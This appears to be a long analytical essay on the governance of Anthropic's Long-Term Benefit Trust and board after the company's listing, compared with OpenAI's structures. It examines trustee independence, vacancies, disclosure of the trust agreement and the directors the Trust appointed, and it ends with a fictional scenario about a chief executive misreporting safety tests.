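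The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's risk limits. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend meetings of the company's board but can't sit on it.

| | OpenAI's charity in 2023 | OpenAI Group since October 2025 | Anthropic since its listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors must serve | The charitable mission | Three interests, but only the mission on safety and security | Three interests on every question |
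| Who can go to court over it | State attorneys general | Shareholders with a large enough stake; California, under its agreement | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Who must agree to change the purpose | The charity's board, subject to the attorneys general's supervision | The Foundation, after warning California; company law also applies | The board and shareholders, with a simple majority as the legal minimum |

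Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 concessions in the agreements with the two states and called the mission-only rule the most important. Under that rule, an OpenAI director could not argue for releasing the doubtful model by saying that each month of delay costs $2 billion. But a director who was thinking about the $2 billion could still argue for release by saying that people need the model, or that OpenAI can't carry out its mission without leading the field. Kolter's committee is a firmer safeguard, because it can stop the release without having to prove anyone's motives.

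CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the deal had many gaps. The deal depends on elected officials who have many other things to do, so an attorney general with little interest in AI could attend every quarterly meeting and never enforce anything.

### Permission without much enforcement

Anthropic has less outside enforcement than OpenAI had in 2023 or has now. The case for Anthropic's arrangement is that directors need permission to forgo profit more than they need supervision. If shareholders could easily sue over every costly delay, cautious directors would release models to avoid lawsuits. The safe harbour removes that fear, and it also means no Anthropic director can honestly claim that the law forced them to put profit first.

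This is an advantage, but it would have done little for OpenAI's directors, who already had permission to dismiss Altman. A safe harbour doesn't stop employees from threatening to quit, so Anthropic's directors could be entirely safe from lawsuits and still be forced to reverse a decision.

An attorney general would not have saved OpenAI's directors that week either. Public officials are too slow to decide whether a board should release a model on a given day, and most of them would decide badly. They are much more useful when a company tries to dismantle its own safeguards, because that takes months and leaves documents. Anthropic's lack of outside enforcement matters most in that situation. If its founders and employees voted to end the Trust, the law on public benefit corporations would not require them to notify any public official or get an official's consent.

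The third weakness of OpenAI's board was that its duty was so broad it ruled out hardly anything. The duty of Anthropic's directors is at least as broad. They must give some weight to shareholders, so it would be harder for them to argue, as Helen Toner reportedly did, that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But they can justify other decisions in more ways than OpenAI's directors could, because they have three interests to balance instead of one. Many more people can now sue them, but only on very narrow grounds.

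Anthropic has added trustees who can act on their own judgement of how well the directors have balanced those interests. If they think a Trust-elected director has put revenue ahead of safety, they can remove that director without proving waste to a judge, though the extra approval rule applies if it is the designated director. That is a better remedy than OpenAI's critics had in 2023, provided that the trustees are willing to use it.

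## How independent the trustees are and what the public can see

The trustees can replace most of Anthropic's directors without having to prove anything in court, but they must be willing to go against the company's wishes. None of them owns a stake in Anthropic, which makes that easier. But Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, the company still gets advance notice of each new one, and in August 2026 one trustee left to take a senior job at Anthropic.

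### How someone becomes a trustee

Since the first five trustees took office, the trustees have elected new members themselves. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the trustees had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each appointment and consider their views. Under the final prospectus, as Zinner describes it, the trustees decide by majority vote and give the board's nominating committee advance notice.

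If the trustees now have to give notice rather than consult, they have slightly more freedom, because they no longer have to ask Dario Amodei for his opinion. He will presumably still give it, since his sister sits on the committee that receives the notice. Neither requirement, as described, gives the company a veto. That is an improvement on OpenAI in 2023, where the board chose its own new members and Altman sat on it.

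Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a job is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Of those five, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, is still a trustee. But he is the only person who was a trustee for all four later appointments.

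Trustees serve one-year terms and can be re-elected without limit. The lawyers said the short terms were meant to make trustees face frequent reassessment by their peers. In 2023, Anthropic and its lawyers described no way to remove a trustee other than the override and declining to re-elect them.

Anthropic's trust agreement probably has a rule for removing trustees before their terms end, because such documents usually do. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, has published its trust agreement, and about four pages of it cover the appointment, resignation and removal of trustees. Coverage of Anthropic's listing has focused on votes and share classes rather than on how trustees can be removed.

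A one-year term is an odd choice for trustees who may have to make unpopular decisions. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, gives its governors 14-year terms, partly so that they don't have to worry about reappointment. An Anthropic trustee faces reappointment every year. Fellow trustees make the decision, not the company, which is a real protection. But when only three people are serving, two who want to avoid conflict can wait a few months until the third's term ends and then choose not to renew it.

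Anthropic says trustees hold no shares, receive none of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. Its announcements don't give the amount. The fee would have to be large to sway people with careers like theirs, and the company can't end a trustee's pay by refusing to renew the appointment.

The ban on equity, as Anthropic describes it, applies to shares that trustees own themselves. Several trustees have run charities, and Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund, which will make grants to philanthropic organisations, holds shares worth about $70 billion at the offer price. If a trustee's charity applied for a grant, the trustee would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company even without owning shares.

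### Nine trustees in three years

| Trustee | Background on joining | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | 2023 to the present |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety | 2023 to April 2024 |
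| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a charity working in poor countries | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, an effective altruist organisation | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; formerly at the National Security Council and State Department | June 2025 to the present |
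| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former justice of the California Supreme Court | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Nobel Prize-winning economist; chair of the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 | July 2026 to the present |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science | October 2026 to the present |

(A tenth trustee, a Delaware trust company, has no vote on any of this. It handles a few administrative matters that keep the Trust under Delaware law.)

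Matheny left because RAND's policy work might have conflicted with the role, and Christiano left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trustees took more than a year to replace either one. In January 2026 two more trustees left and one joined. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported two open seats before Stubbs's appointment and one after it. That seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

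| Period | Trustees serving | Empty seats | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| April 2024 to June 2025 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| January to July 2026 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| July to August 2026 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| August to October 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| October to November 2026 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Anthropic announced a Trust of five people in September 2023, and the Trust had five members for about three months. It has had at least one empty seat for 35 months in a row, and two empty seats for 22 of those months.

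The longest gap in the Trust's membership was badly timed because it included late 2024, when the Trust apparently gained the right to choose a majority of the board. Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees then, and any two of them could have outvoted the third on who should join the Trust.

The trustees seem to make a habit of leaving seats empty. They don't need anyone's permission to fill their own vacancies, yet about a third of their seats have been empty since December 2023. They also haven't filled a vacant board seat since May. Slow recruitment is not always a fault, since a bad trustee could do more harm than a vacancy. The search for the first five trustees took a year, and a former chair of the Federal Reserve is probably hard to recruit.

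### From AI safety to economics and national security

In 2023 Anthropic described the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its registration statement lists the same four fields as the expertise the Trust is intended to have. But when Anthropic introduced Bernanke in July 2026, it described the trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. This description accurately omitted AI safety, because no specialist in it has joined the Trust since Christiano left.

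Most of the effective altruists among the trustees have left too. Robinson, who was running the Centre for Effective Altruism by the time he left, had the most obvious link to the movement.

Mowshowitz concluded from the listing documents that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees of this kind know how large institutions go wrong, but are less likely to know when a model is about to go wrong.

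The Trust and the company defend the change by saying that AI now affects far more than technology. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said that AI was becoming a defining factor in competition between countries and that the Trust needed people who understood this (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said she expected Bernanke's judgement to help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies.

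A better defence is that trustees choose directors and don't test models. Someone who has spent decades appointing people and watching them perform may be good at that without knowing how a neural network works. Eminent outsiders would also be harder to dismiss in a public dispute. At OpenAI, critics used Helen Toner's and Tasha McCauley's ties to effective altruism to cast doubt on their motives. It would be difficult to persuade investors that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, doesn't understand the effects of a falling share price.

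Anthropic created the Trust mainly for extreme events, but someone has to recognise when one is happening. Suppose the company's own researchers disagree about whether a model could help build a weapon. A trustee who can't follow the argument has to decide whom to believe, and the managers who want to release the model will have plenty of experts to argue their case. The trustees could appoint a director with the right expertise before a crisis, but they would need some way to tell a good AI safety researcher from a merely confident one.

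Fontaine's appointment raises a different concern. In welcoming him, Dario Amodei said that he himself had "long believed" that democratic nations should keep their lead in responsible AI development, according to Anthropic. On this view, slowing down weakens the country's security as well as costing the company money, so a trustee who shared it might need a lot of persuading to support a long delay. Fontaine may be perfectly willing to support one, but his expertise gives managers who oppose a delay an extra argument to try on him.

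Stubbs's background may partly address the critics' concerns. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which almost nobody had expected, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that gives the US government independent advice on defence and technology. He is an astrophysicist, not an AI safety researcher, but he is probably the best prepared of the four current trustees to notice when a technical report's conclusion doesn't follow. Daniela Amodei praised him for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". If he does the same at Anthropic, he may reach conclusions that she and the company's other leaders don't welcome.

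### The trustee who became an executive

When Cuéllar joined the Trust on 21 January 2026, he had already arranged to leave the Carnegie Endowment in July and return to Stanford University to run a research centre and a scholarship programme. This makes it unlikely that he became a trustee to get a job at Anthropic.

On 4 August, just over six months after he joined, Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, according to Dastin's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. He leads the company's policy work and its dealings with governments around the world. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, and had previously helped choose the directors who oversee her.

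Nothing suggests that Cuéllar broke a rule by leaving the Trust to join Anthropic. He held no equity as a trustee, and the conditions Anthropic has announced for trustees concern their finances while they serve and include nothing about later jobs. If the trust agreement restricts later employment, either the restriction didn't cover this case or somebody waived it.

A ban on equity and a ban on later employment address different conflicts of interest. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trustee owned $5 million of Anthropic shares and that delaying a model would cut the share price by 2%. Supporting the delay would cost that trustee $100,000. Now suppose another trustee owns no shares but has a one in ten chance of an executive job that comes with $20 million of them, and expects to lose that chance by fighting the managers in public. The expected cost of the fight is $2 million. The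 equity ban would prevent only the smaller conflict.

A trustee who owns shares has the same interests as the shareholders. One who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to please its managers, who since the listing are the people the Trust most needs to check. That hope is also harder to detect, because a shareholding would at least be recorded somewhere, while nothing would reveal the hope of a job until the appointment was announced.

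During his six months as a trustee, Cuéllar was one of three in office both in April, when the Trust elected the director who completed its majority on the board, and when it chose Bernanke, at most five weeks before Cuéllar moved to Anthropic. Both choices look sensible, and it would be strange to recruit someone of Bernanke's stature in the hope that he would be compliant. But outsiders can't tell from the dates alone when Cuéllar and the company began discussing the job, or whether he was already a possible future employee when he voted on either appointment.

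Anthropic has a fair case for hiring him. His experience suits a company that deals with many governments, and the company probably got to know him through the Trust, which is a common way to find a job. He may also do more for the mission from inside the company. A strict ban on such hires could put off candidates who expect to spend their careers in AI policy, and the Trust already struggles to fill its seats.

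A milder rule would avoid most of the problem. Since 2002, US law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. In effect, auditors have to wait before taking those jobs. Trustees could accept a similar wait before joining Anthropic. They could also agree to tell the other trustees if the company approached them about a job, and to take no part in decisions during the talks. Neither rule would put off many people who wanted to be trustees for the right reasons.

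Having no such rule mainly hurts the trustees who remain. Cuéllar's departure left three trustees for eleven weeks while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Every trustee from now on will also know that a good relationship with the company can lead to a job there.

Christiano, the first AI safety specialist among Anthropic's trustees, now helps oversee Anthropic's main rival. He became a director of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and attends meetings of OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer.

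### What the public could read, and when

Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, but the public had to wait more than three years to check the company's description of it against the trust agreement. On 7 October 2026, loops asked for the agreement to be published along with the Voting Agreement, the contract that might limit which directors the trustees can choose. The Trust had no legal duty to file anything publicly, but loops argued that the public has an interest in knowing who controls Anthropic's models because the company's stated purpose is to benefit humanity. loops wanted both documents immediately but accepted that waiting a month or two for the listing would be "not that bad".

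The trust agreement appeared nineteen days later, among the 33 exhibits to the registration statement. Rijo went through the exhibits and described what each group contained:

| Document | Before 26 October 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Available from the State of Delaware | Published with the listing documents, as are the bylaws |
| Trust agreement | Unpublished | Published |
| Investors' rights agreement | Unpublished | Published |
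| Voting Agreement | Unpublished | Not among the exhibits Rijo describes |
| Contract on the trustees' access to information | Summarised by Anthropic's lawyers | Not among the exhibits Rijo describes |
| Financing agreements with suppliers | Unpublished | Published, with large parts blacked out |

The founders' agreement, which has far more effect on who wins a shareholder vote, came out at the same time.

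The missing Voting Agreement may no longer matter much, because such contracts at private companies usually end when the company lists. But the Trust elected all three of its current directors before the listing, so any limits the agreement put on the trustees' choice may still affect who sits on the board. The contract on access to information matters more, since the trustees still rely on it. That contract may be part of another exhibit, but if it isn't, the public has only the lawyers' short summary of when Anthropic can refuse the trustees' requests.

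Some of the blacked-out passages are also relevant to the trustees' independence. Part of Google's funding depends on Anthropic's revenue, and the targets are among the details withheld. Delaying a major model could cause Anthropic to miss a target. If the trustees pressed for a delay, the public could not tell how much funding was at stake in addition to the lost sales. Companies can legally keep such terms private, and competitors would like to see them.

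Anthropic has said little to its critics about this. KSL reported that the company declined to comment when Reuters wrote about its governance plans in October. The filing came closest to a reply, but it was probably prompted more by securities law than by any blog post, because a company selling shares to the public has to disclose the contracts that matter to buyers.

Anthropic should have published the trust agreement in 2023. It had asked lawyers to search the design for weaknesses, and outside readers would have continued that work for free. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, pointed out that well-meaning drafters could easily leave such a body too weak to work. Investors might have objected to publication, or the company might have wanted to keep changing the terms in private. Either would be an understandable reason to delay for a few months, but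 Anthropic has now asked people to trust a summary for three years.

The published prospectus also leaves some basic questions unanswered. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement in it that the board make the final decision on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. According to Popular AI, executives and staff decide how to build and release Claude under the board's supervision, so a release could go ahead without any director or trustee voting on it.

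OpenAI is not especially open. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires it to publish so little. But OpenAI's agreement with California is public, and it explicitly allows a safety committee to stop a release. Anthropic's trust agreement is now public too, but it doesn't show how the trustees voted, which requests for information the company refused, or what advice the company ignored.

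### Whether the trustees would know enough

OpenAI's directors depended on Altman for most of what they knew about the company. Anthropic's trustees are further from the business than those directors were, because they don't sit on the board. To make up for this, they have a contractual right to request information, and the company can refuse these requests only on limited grounds.

Anthropic first decides whether it is justified in refusing to give the trustees information. A trustee who disagreed could argue, or perhaps go to court, but the Trust's power over board seats is a much better way to get an answer. A manager who withheld a safety report would have to explain why to directors whom the trustees could replace. OpenAI's outside directors could make a similar threat in 2023, since they could dismiss the chief executive, but they had no written list of what he could keep from them.

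How well this would work depends on the kind of secret. Anthropic must give the trustees advance notice of certain major actions, but loops mentions no such duty for an ordinary product launch like ChatGPT's. The trustees might learn of such a launch from the directors they elected or from the news.

Anthropic's public listing has made it harder to hide financial interests such as Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund. The exhibits to its securities filings include the two documents that let Dario Amodei vote shares owned by charities, so a trustee can learn of that arrangement without asking him. This is probably the clearest improvement on OpenAI's position in 2023, and it is mostly due to securities law.

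OpenAI's directors could learn about the behaviour Ilya Sutskever described in his memo only from people who worked with Altman, because no filing would have exposed it. Anthropic's trustees have some contact with staff. Bernanke, for example, is to advise on the company's economic research, so he will presumably get to know economists who have no particular need to protect the chief executive. The same work could make him feel like a colleague of the people he is supposed to check, but a trustee who never met any employees would be worse off.

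These contacts, however, are likely to follow the trustees' expertise, with economists talking to Bernanke and people who work on national security talking to Fontaine. The researchers who test models for dangerous abilities would probably be the first to see a serious problem, and no trustee shares their field, though Stubbs could learn it. The trustees could also use their right to request "resources" to ask for an expert adviser of their own, who would have time to read what the company sends. Shah and Fontaine each run another organisation, so they can't spend their weeks going through test results.

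Anthropic's announcements about the Trust don't mention a way for staff to reach the trustees, such as an anonymous hotline like OpenAI's. A hotline would cost very little to set up, and an employee worried about the chief executive could use it without going through anyone who reports to him.

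## The directors the Trust has chosen and what they have done

Trustees who can't follow every test result depend heavily on the directors they choose. The Trust has put four people on Anthropic's board, and three are still there. All four have held senior jobs in large organisations, and none is an AI safety researcher.

### Four appointments

Jay Kreps, who co-founded and still ran the data infrastructure company Confluent, was the first director the Trust chose. In *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*, Anthropic emphasised his experience of building and scaling technology firms, which it said would help it serve a growing number of business customers. Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, expected Kreps to guide Anthropic "through the scale that is to come" while upholding its commitment to safe AI. Kreps listed his own hopes for the company, starting with expanding the business and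 ending with responsible deployment. The announcement was published on 29 May 2024, according to an aggregator's summary, Plushcap's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* (2024).

Anthropic announced in the same post that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board to concentrate on his work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser had spent much of his career on the risks of advanced AI and had once run a research institute devoted to them. The trustees hadn't chosen him and, as far as anyone knows, didn't push him out. But the board lost its only outside specialist in AI risk just as the Trust's first director arrived, and the trustees have not appointed another.

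Reed Hastings followed a year later, on 28 May 2025 (*Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joins Anthropic's board of directors*, 2025). He had led Netflix for more than 25 years and had served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. Anthropic again said the Trust had chosen the director. Shah cited Hastings's leadership, his philanthropy and his interest in AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity, including AI's effects on work, relationships and education.

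Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board on 13 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. At General Motors, he played a key part in the company's return to the stock market. He had also worked on several presidential transitions and written a book about them.

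Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board. The other seats were accounted for, so loops concluded that the Trust must have appointed him. Anthropic's next announcement supports this. In April the company said that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the seven-member board, which is possible only if Liddell was one of the four.

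Liddell's is the only one of the four announcements without a statement from Shah, though the omission may be an accident of drafting. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, described Liddell's judgement and experience as "exactly what we seek on our board". This is slightly odd for an executive to say about a director whom the Trust chose to supervise her.

Vas Narasimhan, a doctor and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, was appointed on 14 April 2026 (the date is from Parallax's blog post *The Trust*), which gave the Trust's directors a majority of the board. Anthropic said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the world's most regulated industries. Early in his career he worked on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis programmes in poorer countries.

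Kreps stepped down that May. loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest, but this is only a presumption.

### How late they were

The table matches each appointment with the seat the Trust could have been filling, taking the seats in the order they became available. The 2024 dates depend on Zach Stein-Perlman's reading of the old charter.

| Director | Appointment announced | Trust entitled to the seat from | Approximate wait |
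|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | 29 May 2024 | 2023 | 8 months from the Trust's public launch |
| Reed Hastings | 28 May 2025 | July 2024 | 10 months |
| Chris Liddell | 13 February 2026 | November 2024 | 15 months |
| Vas Narasimhan | 14 April 2026 | February 2026 | 2 months |
| Kreps's successor | None, apparently | May 2026 | 6 months so far |

Going by these dates, the seats open to the trustees have all been filled for two or three months in total. This was the case for a few weeks in the summer of 2024, before the second seat became available, and again for the five weeks between Narasimhan's arrival and Kreps's departure.

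Stein-Perlman, who wrote *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, welcomed Kreps's appointment but wanted to know whether it had happened on schedule. He suspected that it hadn't, and that Anthropic had timed the announcement to prevent bad publicity from his essay. He was about 75% confident of something like this, and also guessed that the appointment itself had been in preparation for some time. He later complained that the Trust had not filled Muehlhauser's old seat.

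Anthropic explained in these announcements why it welcomed each director, but not why the trustees had taken so long. The delay may be partly because only three trustees were serving for most of 2024 and the first half of 2025. But the hardest part of recruiting a director is finding someone good who will accept, and three well-connected people recruiting for a famous company should be able to do that in less than ten months.

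The Trust had a better excuse for not choosing a third director. After Hastings joined, all five board seats were taken. The two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi held three, and Kreps and Hastings held the other two. One of the first three would have had to leave before the Trust could use its right to a third director. In February 2026 the board grew to seven, which made room for a majority chosen by the Trust without anyone losing a seat.

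This makes the trustees look more considerate than lazy. It also means that for more than a year they had the right to elect a majority and didn't insist on it when a founder or an investor would have had to lose a seat. Perhaps nothing in that year was worth a fight. But people who are reluctant to ask a colleague to leave the board may find it harder to ask the company to give up a product launch.

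### Executives or researchers

Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety, and that description fits the directors even better than the trustees. A recruiter choosing a board for a large, respectable software company might have picked much the same people.

The directors the Trust has chosen have real advantages over the outsiders on OpenAI's board in 2023. Ilya Sutskever later blamed that board's rush to dismiss Sam Altman on its inexperience. OpenAI's next board seems to have learned from this, since the first three outsiders it added had all held senior jobs in large organisations. Hastings and Liddell have seen how large companies handle investors, lawyers and the press in a crisis. They seem unlikely to dismiss a chief executive without first asking who would take over.

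Hastings's time on Facebook's board is particularly relevant because Mark Zuckerberg controlled most of the shareholder vote, so the outside directors could advise and object but could not expect shareholders to overrule him. Anthropic's founders now also hold a majority of the general vote, but unlike Facebook's outside directors, Hastings holds a seat that the founders can't take away through an ordinary election.

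Narasimhan is the most interesting choice for safety. Drug companies spend years testing products that might bring in billions, and they abandon many of them. Someone who has run one won't be surprised by the idea that a promising product should wait for more evidence. But a drug company also has to convince a regulator before it can sell anything. If Novartis misjudges a trial, the regulator's experts may catch the mistake. Anthropic has no such regulator, so Narasimhan and his colleagues may have to supply some of the scepticism themselves.

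Outside directors will find it hard to check the company's safety work without technical knowledge. The two directors who know most about AI safety are almost certainly Dario Amodei, one of the early researchers in the field, and Daniela Amodei, who ran safety and policy at OpenAI. If an outside director wants to know whether a test for dangerous abilities is any good, the best-informed directors to ask are the two executives whose work the director is supposed to check. Both may answer honestly. OpenAI's directors also had to take Altman's word about safety, and that arrangement failed when they stopped believing him.

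The knowledge will matter more as Anthropic uses AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as making this the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. A board will then have to judge whether it still understands what the company's systems are doing, and thirty years of experience in corporate finance would be of little help in making that judgment.

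The board can have both boardroom experience and knowledge of AI safety. The Trust has four seats, and the empty one is the obvious place for an AI safety researcher. With executives in the other three, the board would still have plenty of people who understand company finances.

Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", but on the prospectus cover it does not describe the directors they elect that way. Companies commonly pay directors partly in shares. If Anthropic does so, directors who own its stock will vote on any expensive delay, and the trustees, who own none, will not have a vote.

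### The committees

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members on 27 October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The Trust chose both of them, and neither works for the company. Directors chosen by the Trust make up half of the full board.

The report does not describe the committee's powers. The comparison with OpenAI is awkward for Anthropic, because the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can require changes or stop a release. Stokel-Walker explains that OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate normally makes the final decision after an internal group has assessed the risks. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist, and Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, now sits on the Foundation's board. OpenAI now has more safety researchers in its oversight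 bodies than Anthropic does, even though its board handled the 2023 crisis badly.

A two-person committee is also small for the subject. Narasimhan has a drug company to run, and if he and Liddell disagree, neither can outvote the other. They could make up for much of this by hiring technical advisers who report to them rather than to management, but nobody outside the company seems to know whether they have.

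Hastings's role as lead independent director is useful because Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, is also part of Anthropic's management. The role gives outsiders who want to discuss management someone to approach who isn't part of it.

She also sits on the nominating committee, so she could help force an employee vote on a designated director whom the trustees want because that person is likely to be difficult. If the employees sided with the Trust, the committee would only have delayed the appointment, but a candidate with other offers might not wait for the result.

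Other committees will take up much of the outside directors' time. Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies does not cover the audit committee, which checks the accounts and must eventually have at least three independent members. With one seat empty, Anthropic has only four directors who don't work for it, so all of them will be busy. They must finish work on the accounts by set deadlines, but they can usually postpone discussing a concern about next year's model until the next meeting.

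### Looking for a decision they changed

The Trust could also influence Anthropic through advice. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, cite one unnamed person who said that trustees often attend board meetings, advise on policy and safety, and earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. If so, the trustees are closer to the business than their formal role suggests. Directors may also listen more carefully to advice from people who can remove them.

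But no public source appears to show that the Trust or one of its directors has ever changed a decision at Anthropic. Four episodes from 2026 are the best places to look for such evidence.

The first concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous models. Earlier versions committed the company to hold a model back if its safeguards weren't ready. Parallax says this commitment ended on 24 February 2026, seven weeks before the Trust's appointees became a majority, and treats that sequence as central. The same post wrongly describes the trustees as unpaid, so it should be read with some caution. The policy then in force required the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust. The trustees and their three directors should therefore have had a chance to object, although Liddell had been on the board for only eleven days. If any of them did object, they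 didn't stop the change and haven't spoken publicly about it since.

By then, the Trust had been entitled to choose a majority of the board for fifteen months but had not done so. If it had, the board might still have approved the same revision, but the Trust's directors would have had the votes to refuse it.

In the same month, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to cut the company off. The Trust should make such costly refusals easier, but this one is poor evidence of its power. Dario Amodei publicly led the refusal himself, so directors who agreed with him had no need to overrule him. Liddell's knowledge of Trump's White House may have been useful in private, but that is speculation.

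Mowshowitz concluded from the October listing documents that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, except to let in outside evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this. A Trust-elected director may have argued for more caution in the five weeks between the documents and the announcement, but so may Amodei or almost any member of his safety staff. It is also possible that Anthropic was simply cautious about promising a delay in the listing documents.

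The fourth episode is the new charter. Weinberg and Pau reported on 18 August that the plan to give the founders extra votes could still change, so the board must have settled it after Kreps left, when it had six directors. The three whom the Trust hadn't chosen were not a majority, and under the old rules the chief executive couldn't break a tie on a matter in which he had a personal interest. So unless a director missed the meeting, at least one Trust-elected director must have voted for the charter. If changes affecting the Trust still required three-quarters of the board, at least two did.

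That charter gave the founders 50.1% of the general vote and allowed the nominating committee to contest one of the Trust's seats. The clearest decision that anyone can attribute to the Trust's directors therefore strengthened the people they supervise, and is hardly an example of standing up to the founders. The directors may have had good reasons. Founders who care about the mission could be better partners for the Trust than impatient investors, and the directors may have negotiated to avoid something worse.

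An effective board's influence on everything else would often go unrecorded. If Narasimhan told Amodei in private that a safety plan was too thin, and Amodei improved it before the next meeting, the minutes would show only a sensible plan and a unanimous vote. Managers may also drop ideas that they expect the directors to dislike, which leaves nothing to record. A board that approved whatever it received would have the same record of unanimous votes.

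The two possibilities are not quite equally likely, however. If the Trust's directors had blocked something large, some version of the story would probably have come out by now, since people close to Anthropic have told reporters about the trustees' pay and the founders' shares. Smaller influence would be much easier to keep quiet. Most plausibly, these directors ask useful questions and have not yet forced the company to do anything it strongly opposed. They were a majority for only five weeks, so for most of the period they couldn't have done so without help from other directors.

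Future evidence about the directors should be better. A listed American company must tell the public when a director resigns over a known disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and must publish any letter the director has written about it. Kreps left before that rule covered Anthropic. If Hastings or Liddell resigned in protest now, investors would learn the reason within days. This gives each of them some leverage over the Amodeis, even when the board is tied.

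### Experience and preparation

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive without a willing successor or a convincing public explanation. The Trust's chosen directors are far less likely to make those mistakes. Liddell has studied how one administration hands over to the next. Hastings handed Netflix to successors who had spent years in senior jobs there. Narasimhan runs a company that regularly has to explain bad news about its products to doctors, officials and shareholders.

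Their experience doesn't mean they have prepared anything. A prepared board would know who could run Anthropic for six months if Dario Amodei suddenly couldn't, and would have asked that person. It would also have chosen its own lawyers and agreed who would speak to the staff. Boards seldom publish such plans, so the absence of one from Anthropic's announcements is weak evidence that none exists.

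Succession planning is more awkward at Anthropic than at most companies. Dario Amodei's natural stand-in is his sister, who also chairs the board. She would normally take part in any discussion of succession, and the outside directors could hardly discuss every possibility in front of her. Nasdaq expects independent directors to meet regularly without executives present, which gives Hastings a routine occasion to raise the subject. At OpenAI, Sutskever had to send his concerns to the outside directors in a disappearing email, whereas Anthropic's outside directors can put succession on an agenda. If they do so when there is no crisis, nobody need take it as a threat.

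## How a dismissal of the chief executive would play out at Anthropic

Nobody has reported an attempt to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, or a vote by its directors to block a model. The two cases below are inferred from the current rules. Their details are fictional and describe no real accusation.

In both cases, the trustees have filled the board's empty seat, so the Trust has chosen four of the seven directors. If it had chosen only three, the first case would probably end quickly. By default, Delaware law requires a majority of all the seats for a valid board meeting, which here means four, so the Trust's three directors couldn't act if the others didn't attend. They would most likely need Yasmin Razavi's vote, and she may not keep her seat. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters story about a draft of the prospectus, described the seat's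 future holder as "still-to-be-named".

### Case one: the directors stop believing the chief executive

Suppose two senior researchers tell Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, that the chief executive told the board a set of safety tests was complete when he knew it wasn't. Hastings and the other three Trust-elected directors hire a law firm. Its lawyers interview a dozen employees and then put the accusation to the chief executive. His answer doesn't satisfy the directors.

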